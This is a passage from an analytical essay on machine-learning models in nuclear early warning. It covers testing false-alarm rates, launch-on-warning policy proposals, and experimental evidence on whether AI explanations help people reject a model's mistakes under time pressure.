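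American law contains little about testing warning models. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which contains the policy on nuclear safeguards that Hays quotes, sets no standard for testing and doesn't mention explanation. Its full text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, opens with Congress's opinion that AI offers opportunities to strengthen the security of "early warning networks". In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning. The section doesn't forbid that, but strengthening a network's security could mean little more than protecting it from hackers.

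The next year's act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on evaluating AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also have the Pentagon's test office ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and set up a store of data on failures and near misses.

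These rules are mainly about weapons that choose targets, so a model that only assesses a warning might fall outside them. The test office also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October 2026, while the Senate's had reached only the committee stage.

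### Thirty-four years without a false alarm

The invented model in the ratify-or-ignore example raised a false alarm once in 100,000 hours. Suppose its makers want to prove that the rate is at least that good. If false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

With λ at 1 in 100,000, this chance falls to 5 per cent when T is 100,000 × ln 20, or about 300,000 hours (34 years). A run of that length without a false alarm would show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms come less than once in 100,000 hours. The test would have to last 54 years if one false alarm occurred, and 72 years if two did.

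The test is also hard to pass. A model that only just met the standard would have a 5 per cent chance of running for 34 years without a false alarm, and a model with a tenth of that false-alarm rate would have about a 74 per cent chance.

Retraining produces a new model and, strictly speaking, restarts the count of test hours. If engineers retrain every year, no version collects more than about 8,800 hours. A year without a false alarm shows only that false alarms come less often than once in 2,900 hours, or about four months. At that rate, an alarm in the earlier crisis example would mean a 22 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. Even after such a year, an officer couldn't rule out either figure.

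### Ways to shorten the test

Engineers can replay old satellite recordings instead of waiting for new data. At a thousand times normal speed, 300,000 hours of recordings would take less than two weeks to replay, and engineers could repeat the test after every retraining. This is the best reply to the calculation, and it removes most of the delay caused by restarting the count.

There may not be enough recordings, however. The first of the current system's geosynchronous satellites went up in 2011. A complete archive since then would contain about 131,000 hours, enough to show a rate below one false alarm in 44,000 hours, or about five years. Recordings from older satellites would extend the archive, but a model might behave differently on data from a different sensor, and the next set of satellites will raise the same problem. Engineers also can't test a model on recordings they used to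 train it, and if they keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same archive, they are in effect training it on that archive.

Running many sensors in parallel does not shorten the test. Six satellites collect six hours of data in every hour, but they also have six chances to raise a false alarm. For the whole system to stay below one false alarm in 100,000 hours, each satellite must stay below one in 600,000. Proving that takes 1.8 million satellite-hours, which six satellites would still need 300,000 hours to collect. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree would help much more, provided their errors are independent.

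Another reply is to freeze the model so that its test record keeps growing. But the record covers only the conditions of the test, and conditions change as countries build new missiles and companies open new launch pads. The network in the earlier example that mistook a weather satellite for an attack could have had a perfect record until the civilian pad opened. Engineers might do better to retrain rarely, replay the archive each time, and look closely at every track whose score has changed. If only a few have changed, it seems too strict to discard everything the engineers learned from the previous version.

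Engineers could also learn from near misses. If false tracks score above 0.5 every week and above 0.7 every few months, engineers can estimate how often one will cross the alarm threshold of 0.8. The estimate assumes that rare false alarms have the same causes as the more common near misses.

The 34 years would also apply to rule-based software, and nobody could have waited that long before switching on the first warning satellites. Engineers made up for some of the missing hours by reading the rules and testing each part separately. They can do much less of this with a neural network, so the explanation methods that Wood would leave to designers are part of how designers could establish reliability.

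### No attacks to miss

Missed attacks are even harder to test for. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, engineers would need to see it detect 299 in a row, but there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks to test it on.

They can establish much more with single launches. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and at that rate the crews at Buckley see 299 launches in 15 to 50 shifts. Smaller samples are weaker evidence than they seem. If Northrop Grumman's study of false tracks did include only about 80 real ones, its perfect score on them would still be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 4 per cent.

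A launch of hundreds of missiles at once, perhaps with the satellites under attack too, has happened only in simulations. Realistic simulations are also dangerous because they can be mistaken for real attacks. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which set off a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains all the data the sensors would produce during one. People had to look outside the sensor data to discover the mistake.

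A long test on real sensor data wouldn't have revealed this problem, since the alarm didn't come from anything a satellite detected. Nor would a simulation, because engineers testing whether a model could recognise an attack would feed it something very like that tape and mark "attack" as the right answer. A fail-safe review of the whole system might catch the kind of fault that occurred here, where a training tape could reach a live computer.

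## The view that the deadline is the problem

Even officers who know a model's reasons or its test record have only a few minutes to use that knowledge. Some retired commanders and nuclear analysts think that is too little time, however good the screens and tests are, and would change the deadline instead. They accept the ratify-or-ignore argument's claim that nobody has time to investigate a warning, but they blame a policy that a president could change.

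In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine a technical sergeant on duty at Buckley in 2028. He is used to false alarms and has always checked for them by comparing the warning with the sensor's settings and raw data, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. His screen now shows an incoming missile, which he has been trained to evaluate and report in less than two minutes.

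Leaving out the data is a design choice, because software can show a score and also let the operator open the measurements behind it. But even with the data, the sergeant could make only one or two checks in two minutes. Falcone and colleagues want to change what happens after he reports, rather than improve his screen.

### Deciding under attack

Their proposal comes from James Winnefeld's *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), where he calls it "decide under attack". Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

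A president who received a warning could order a delayed strike by submarines, bombers that had taken off immediately, and any land-based missiles that survived. The forces would wait a few hours before striking, and the president would cancel the order if the attack turned out not to be real. If a real attack killed the president, the strike would still go ahead.

Winnefeld wants to prevent two disasters: an unsure president might do nothing during a real attack, or might fire missiles, which can't be recalled, at a country that hasn't attacked. He has watched many exercises and thinks a president is very likely to be unsure.

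The proposal would add hours to a decision for which Marsh's timeline allows 14 to 21 minutes. With that time, the sergeant in the story could report the warning, keep checking it, and correct his report later. A real crew could retrieve the raw data, call the manufacturer, and score the track again with some inputs removed. Much of this would be unnecessary, because after half an hour the crew would know whether warheads had landed. Officers would still need a fast warning for steps they could reverse, such as moving the president or getting bombers off the ground.

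Winnefeld would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who was certain. Falcone and colleagues describe a president who has abandoned it, and argue that merely having the option pressures a president to act hastily. This difference matters a lot if the warning comes from a learned model. With both options available, the president must still choose between them before the warheads land, and a model that displayed 99 per cent could make the president certain, which is Winnefeld's condition for immediate launch.

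A delayed order also becomes dangerous if nobody can recall it. Winnefeld says this would require a false warning and a launch order, followed by the loss of either the whole command system or a president with no successor at hand. He considers that combination extremely unlikely. That seems right if the events coincided by chance, but Falcone and colleagues describe an enemy who might cause them deliberately, by faking a signal on several systems to provoke the order and then cutting communications. They argue that other means of communication would still work, because no warheads would have landed, and that there would be time to use them.

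Presidents might also give a launch order more readily if they knew they could cancel it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president would order an immediate launch in one false alarm out of ten, but a delayed launch in five out of ten. The delayed option would still be safer if fewer than one recall in five failed. Recalls ought to fail much less often than that if the command system is undamaged.

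The Soviet Union tried to gain time in a riskier way. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which the military could activate in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the General Staff had gone silent, it would pass the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, report that it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. Under Winnefeld's plan, by contrast, the president has already given the order, so no machine has to detect whether the country's leaders are dead. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, want the United States to rule out anything like Perimeter and invest in forces that could survive a first strike.

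### Waiting for an explosion

Older proposals would end launch on warning. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued in a 1979 memo against firing missiles quickly on electronic warnings, because he didn't think the warning systems were good enough. The National Security Archive has published the memo. Three generals who later headed Strategic Command also came to favour dropping the option.

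Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT argue in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* (2023) that the president should wait until sensors detect a nuclear explosion. Satellites and radars can't detect whether an incoming missile carries an armed warhead, and Russia has test-fired unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, a base where it also keeps nuclear ones. Better software would not solve this problem, because the sensors don't collect that information.

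On Marsh's timeline, waiting for the first explosion adds only three to six minutes, because the warheads land at minute 30 and a president must decide by minute 24 to 27 if the missiles are to leave before then. But after waiting, the president would know whether the attack was nuclear, which nobody could have established for certain at minute 20 by questioning a model.

If leaders wait during a real attack, they lose missiles in their silos. Montoya and Kemp simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, 10,000 times each, and assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 survived the largest.

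They argue that the smaller force could do the same job. If the United States launched before impact, it would need about 300 of its 400 missiles to hit Russia's silos and nuclear bases, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, those silos and bases would be empty, so the 102 surviving U.S. missiles could cover the other targets. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

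### The case for keeping the option

Adam Lowther, research director at a deterrence institute, and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, replied in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* that the option exists mainly for deterrence. A Russian planner can't know whether the warheads would hit empty silos, so Russia would have to commit a large part of its force to a single strike and hope that the Americans didn't launch before it arrived. If the American missiles couldn't launch quickly, Russia could fire a first wave, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again at those.

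The possibility of a second wave is a good reason to keep the missiles ready to fire. Montoya and Kemp's policy could work with missiles on alert, although Lowther and Williams think taking them off alert is the only way to show that the United States has given up launching on warning. A president who had waited for the first explosion could then launch the surviving missiles before a second wave arrived. Russian planners also couldn't be sure that a president would wait, so some of the uncertainty that Lowther and Williams value would remain.

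Their argument about command is harder to answer. They expect an attack to begin with strikes on warning satellites and with sabotage and cyberattacks on command systems. Conventional cruise missiles could also destroy radars, bombers on the ground and submarines in port. A president who waited might have fewer weapons than Montoya and Kemp count and no way to order their use. Winnefeld, too, thinks it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor if the president died before acting. His plan handles this danger better than waiting does, because the president gives the order before the warheads arrive.

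An attack like this would also undermine launch on warning. Montoya and Kemp point out that without satellites, officers couldn't meet the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, and they would have less time because they would have to wait for radar.

Lowther and Williams say that every known American false alarm is decades old and that another layer of the system caught the mistake each time. This is true of the alarms they discuss, but those layers included people who could compare the warning with something else. A machine-learning model that combined several sensors could merge some of those layers.

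In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) asks whether a surprise attack or a mistaken launch is the greater risk. He criticizes the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review for assuming the danger of a surprise attack without comparing the two. Nobody has reliable numbers for either. The 2022 review kept the option to launch under attack but said that the United States "does not rely on" it for a credible response. If so, the main benefit of keeping it is the extra doubt it creates in Moscow. That benefit seems small compared with the risk of an irreversible mistake, at least while enough submarines are at sea to retaliate.

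### Which minutes a faster model could save

Machine learning might ease the deadline without any change in policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz writes that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for a leader to think more carefully. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that people might need only a few minutes longer than a model to combine the intelligence, but that "those few minutes matter a lot".

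The time a model could save depends on what delays each step. The table uses Marsh's times for a land-based missile. The savings are rough guesses that assume the software works well.

| Step | Marsh's time | What holds it up | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite report gives launch point and direction | by minute 2 | The rocket has to climb and turn before its direction is clear | Up to 1 minute |
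| Crew labels the launch | 30 seconds | A person looking at the evidence | None, if the person still looks |
| Radar confirms | minute 5.5 to 9.5 | The missile has to come into the radar's view | Up to 30 seconds |
| Commander states confidence | 30 seconds | A person making a judgement | None, if the person still judges |
| Officers connect and brief the president | part of the president's 14 to 21 minutes | People talking | 1 to 2 minutes, if software prepares the briefing |
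| Order goes out and missiles fire | 3 to 6 minutes | Checks that the order is genuine | Up to 3 minutes, with fewer checks |

The minute saved on the satellite report would go to the warning crew, who could start their telephone checks earlier. It wouldn't give the president more time, because everyone would still be waiting for radar. If software also recognised the missile in the radar data half a minute sooner, the crew's wait for radar would grow by half a minute, from 3–7 minutes to 3.5–7.5, and the president would gain the other half minute.

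A faster briefing could give the president another minute or two to deliberate. That would be a substantial gain if the president had only six minutes, the lowest published estimate. The gain would be much smaller in a submarine attack. Radar that was half a minute faster would increase the president's time from three minutes to 3.5 in the best case, and would still leave no time in the worst case.

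The most time can be saved in the launch sequence. Horowitz and colleagues note that faster launch procedures give leaders longer to weigh ambiguous information, but leave fewer safeguards against accidents or misuse. According to McDonnell, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review gave maximising decision time as one reason to keep forces ready for prompt launch. A president whose missiles can leave in three minutes can decide later than one whose missiles need six, but this helps only if the president intends to fire before the warheads land.

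Removing false tracks would also let crews look more carefully at those that remain. At 6,500 potential events a month, a new one appears about every seven minutes. If Northrop Grumman's filter removed 80 per cent of the false ones, the gap would grow to about 33 minutes. Crews would then be less likely to be busy with sunlight reflected off a cloud when a real missile launched. But once an alarming track appeared, they would have no more time to judge it than before.

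The greatest benefit would come from stopping false warnings before they reached a leader. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative report, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts, who often mentioned more accurate and timely warning as an opportunity. The report cautions that developers would need artificial data, and suggests having several different models vote on each warning. Such a system could reduce how often leaders face the decision, but the false warnings that got through might be harder to doubt because the models had agreed on them.

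Officers could spend some of the saved seconds interpreting plainer displays. In 1983 Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that "flash" would have been closer to what the satellite had measured, though Petrov would then have had to work out what it meant. In a similar example from Depp and Scharre, software that detects a missile being fuelled could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The second label includes a guess about intent, which an officer in a hurry might not notice.

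### Whether officers would keep the time

If machine learning saves time in a missile warning, officers can use that time for questions only if nobody uses it to act sooner. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that militaries want AI for "decision advantage", and that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. The Irregular Warfare Center goes further and describes systems in all nine nuclear-armed states as engineered to shorten the time between detection and decision, a sweeping claim about programmes that are mostly secret.

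Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, and that China was investing in AI partly so that its troops could identify and respond to a disarming strike faster. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon has since said that China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let China launch its missiles on warning of an attack.

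Better warning could create a deadline where there wasn't one. A country that can't detect an attack in time has to wait for the explosions, which is why Soviet planners at first ruled out launch on warning.

American AI could put pressure on China even if China never used a learned model for warning. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that military researchers were worried that American AI could help to locate and strike the country's missiles. A government with that fear has a reason to fire early. The Federation of American Scientists says in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* that AI could give leaders more time by processing warning data, but that using it to track other countries' nuclear forces could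 be destabilising.

Scharre and Depp noted that the Pentagon's priority is AI outside nuclear operations, so the uses of AI that add pressure may also arrive first. Horowitz warned in a 2026 article that fear of losing a very fast conventional war could push states towards launch on warning or letting lower-ranking commanders fire. He expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack.

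The United States can give its officers the time a model saves more easily than most countries can, because so many of its warheads are on submarines. Commanders could keep the deadline for the crew's first verdict at two and a half minutes even if the model had an answer after one minute, and train crews to use the remaining time to call the sensor sites. They would have to set that rule before a crisis, because during one there would be strong pressure to pass on the model's answer at once.

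## Whether explanations help people catch a wrong machine when time is short

If commanders let warning crews keep the minutes that faster software saves, the crews could use some of them to read the model's explanation. This would help only if people who see a machine's explanation reject more of its mistakes than people who see only its answer. Engineers who want models to give explanations assume this, and the ratify-or-ignore argument depends on it. Researchers have tested the assumption many times, mostly on volunteers recruited online. They usually measure overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong.

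### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker guessed, received some information about a model's prediction, and then chose which answer to submit. On their own, the workers were right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model.

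Some workers saw a confidence score, phrased as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They sided with the model more often when the score was high, as they should have, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too, so a worker who rightly distrusted the model had no better answer.

In a follow-up experiment, nine workers instead saw bars showing Shapley values, much like those in the missile-track example. They switched to the model's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, and their accuracy didn't improve. Nine people are far too few to rule out a modest benefit.

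In a much larger test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The researchers picked items on which the model was about as accurate as people, 84 per cent for reviews and 65 per cent for the LSAT, so that always following it would not be the best strategy. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

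On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent with highlights added. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

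The book reviews were a partial exception. Highlights improved people's accuracy on the model's mistakes there by about 5 per cent, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious anyway. The team also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those items, but didn't get significantly more of them right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured each result as the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

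How good people were at the task without help did matter. When they were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 90. In the same researchers' experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together only 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

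### When an explanation is cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that explanations had so often failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task itself, so many people did neither and accepted the AI's answer.

Five studies tested whether explanations help people catch a wrong AI, using 731 participants and mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. On large mazes, which take a long time to solve by eye, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the path,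 and their overall accuracy rose.

Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace the directions through the maze themselves. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

Money mattered as well. People overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a simplified form, the account says that a person has reason to check an answer when

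p × B > c

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, B is the benefit of catching the mistake, and c is the time and effort that checking takes. In the study that varied the pay, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so checking was worth about 12.5 cents at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower. An explanation helps by reducing c, which it can do only if verifying the explanation takes less time and effort than doing the task unaided.

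The account fits most of the earlier failures, but the maze experiments favored explanations because the researchers made the mistake visible in every wrong one. A real explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, or represent it accurately and still give no sign of what went wrong.

### Reasons written by language models

Paragraphs from a language model seem more like the written maze directions than the highlighted path, because they take time to read and the reader has to match each statement to something in the world. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which such explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when sources were provided or the text was visibly inconsistent. *PaperTrail* (2026) draws on the same study and reports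 that other remedies, such as marking uncertain words or withholding a direct answer, often take extra time without reliably improving people's judgement of when to rely on the model.

Expertise may not protect people from a well-written but wrong argument. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time and the online workers 75.5 per cent. When the AI gave written reasoning instead, the two groups no longer differed significantly, though this doesn't prove that the tutors lost their advantage.

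The best recent evidence for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which again used LSAT questions. People who saw only the model's answer recovered from its mistakes 27.5 per cent of the time. With reasons written by a language model, that rose to 47.5 per cent. Agreement with the model's correct answers also rose, from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent.

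These figures imply that the model was right on 60 per cent of the questions. People who saw only its answers would therefore have done better to accept them all, while people who saw its reasons scored well above the model. The reasons helped people tell good advice from bad, an improvement Bansal and colleagues didn't find on the same kind of question. This may be because a logic problem contains everything a reader needs to check a full written argument and find the faulty step. Even so, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's mistakes.

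Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis on newer studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35).

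In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, an apparent reversal of the 2024 result. Those gains don't show that people caught more of the machine's mistakes, because when a machine is better than its users, they can do better by accepting more of its answers, including the wrong ones. The analysis also can't separate the effect of explanations from other differences between the studies. Overall, the research from 2025 and 2026 confirms the earlier record, though good written reasons can help with problems that readers can check from the page.

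### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, varied when people saw the advice. Their 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

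When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with only 8 per cent for people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The figure rose to 27 per cent under the three designs that encouraged people to think first, with no significant difference among the designs. Nobody saw a suggestion without an explanation, so the fall from 49 to 8 per cent reflects the combined harm of the wrong advice and its explanation. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the explanation.

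Having to think first hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw the AI's advice at once. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people who had to think first were right about 67 per cent of the time, and people who saw the advice at once about 72 per cent. The designs that made people think first therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. If all mistakes are equally serious, these designs help only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

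Only a very bad warning model would be wrong that often on ordinary tracks. But some mistakes in missile warning are more serious than others, and commanders might accept slower or less accurate sorting of routine launches to catch one false attack. The same habit could also lead a crew to reject a correct warning. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from several studies that such designs reduce overreliance but don't make people better at relying on the machine at the right times.

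People also disliked being made to think. Those who trusted the system more and liked it better did worse when it was wrong. In its review of such designs, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

### Adding a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants solved logic puzzles by prescribing medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, always with a short explanation. The main experiment had 316 participants, half of whom saw a timer count down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. They took the timer seriously, although it was only a recommendation.

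| | Accepted wrong or second-best advice, no timer | Accepted it, with timer | Average time per puzzle, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% | 59% | 41 seconds |
| Own answer first, then advice | 36% | 44% | 55 seconds |

Under time pressure, people who gave their own answer first took 14 seconds longer and accepted 15 fewer bad recommendations in every hundred. Accuracy over all puzzles was almost the same in the two groups, at 76 and 74 per cent. People still relied too much on the recommendations, even though every one came with an explanation. Because no recommendations came without explanations, the experiment can't show whether overreliance would have been worse without them.

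*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, uses this result to argue for showing advice first when time is short, since people are then faster and about as accurate. That makes sense in a ward, where delay harms patients and most mistakes do similar harm. In missile warning, the extra bad recommendations people accept when they see advice first matter much more than average accuracy.

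Researchers disagree about whether time pressure generally makes people rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that it does. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call the findings mixed and cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less under time pressure. Much of the conflict may come from whether people see the machine's recommendation before or after reaching their own answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes two experiments in which people in a hurry tended to keep whichever came first.

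If people tend to stick with their first judgment, asking officers to judge a track before they see the model's score would protect them from its mistakes but make them slower to correct their own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case of people failing to correct their own mistake. According to the paper, the cruiser's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

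Trained people do somewhat better than online volunteers, but a wrong AI can still mislead them. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time limits didn't make these reversals more common, but the errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

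The experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to military work. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The cadets did so a little over half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022. The cadets also had less reason to change their answers because they were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent.

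Participants in the experiment learned whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in testing, but they saw no explanation. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, which in general it would be. In this experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever its source. Telling trained officers that a system is well tested could therefore make them more willing to accept its wrong answers as well as its right ones, which is a problem for the view that a good test record is enough.

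### A warning officer with two and a half minutes

A warning crew has two and a half minutes before its first verdict, and about 30 seconds of that to label a track. The crew could read the Shapley bars for the weather-satellite launch in those 30 seconds, but to check the longest bar, the officer has to know what is at the launch site.

Checking the explanation might take ten seconds if a current map of launch pads is next to the bars. If the officer has to telephone somebody, it could take a minute or more, and accepting the score becomes very tempting. Whether an explanation is useful can therefore depend on what else is on the screen. In the maze experiments, the same picture showed the path and the wall, so people could check the path without looking elsewhere.

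How much work the task takes without an explanation also matters. An experienced operator might recognise sunlight on a cloud in a few seconds, and an explanation would then save nothing, as with the small mazes. Explanations help more when a model has combined dozens of measurements that would take a person several minutes to go through. But a short explanation also leaves out the most in those cases, and an officer is least likely to notice what is missing.

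Some mistakes would pass any check of the model's reasons. If the warning computer that ran a training tape in 1979 had had a modern explanation display, it would have shown real missile fields, plausible headings and burns of the right length. An officer who checked each reason would have found nothing wrong and become more confident that the attack was real. Explanations can make it easier to check that a model has interpreted its data sensibly, but they don't help verify that the data came from real missiles.

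Crews could do some of the checking before an alarm. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), airline pilots handled simulated emergencies with several kinds of AI support. When time was critical, they tended to check only the nearest airport, which they could do quickly without AI. But if the system had helped them plan in advance, it could confirm that plan during the emergency, and they needed less time to verify it. A warning crew could begin each shift by reviewing scheduled launches, new launch pads and places where sunlight is likely to cause trouble. The crew could then check an explanation that mentioned one of these in almost no time.

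There might also be time for operators to form their own opinion before seeing the machine's score. The software could mark a track as needing attention but hide its score until the operator had entered a label. The crew would need to see the track and its raw data to do this. The 14 extra seconds in the puzzle experiment would take up about half of the labelling time, and a 30-second wait would take all of it.

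Explanations help the president least, because the president can't judge a satellite track unaided and has nothing to compare the model's reasons with. A clear explanation mostly makes the warning more believable to the president, whether or not it's right. It would be more useful to tell the president which checks the crew made and what they found.

### From online volunteers to warning crews

Most of this evidence comes from people working on unfamiliar tasks, for small sums, with machines that were often wrong.

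| Study | People | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Online workers | 25% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Online workers | 16% on reviews, 35% on the LSAT |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | 25% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Online workers | 20% in most studies |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Online workers | 20%, and second-best another 20% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Large errors on about half the images |

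Training probably helps warning crews with ordinary launches, since the meta-analysis and the pathologists' results both suggest that people who know a task well are better at resisting bad advice. It would help much less with a large attack, which no crew has ever seen.

The rarity of mistakes could make crews more or less likely to catch one, depending on what the model reports. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more errors of overreliance when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A filter that correctly dismisses thousands of false tracks a month would create those conditions. Crews might stop checking its dismissals and miss a real launch among them. But every alarm reporting a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so a crew would probably start out doubting a new one, at least in peacetime. In a crisis, when an attack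 seems more likely, much of that doubt would disappear.

The effect of high stakes is less clear. The maze players overrelied less when more money was at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), by contrast, people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, although the evidence for this was weak. Officers already have a strong incentive to get a nuclear warning right, so B in the cost account is enormous. But some checks take longer than the time left, and more motivation wouldn't shorten a check such as a telephone call.

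Warning crews get less feedback than Zhang and Bansal's participants, who learned after every item whether they had been right and so could work out when to trust the model. Crews can learn this way about test launches and satellite launches, but not about attacks.

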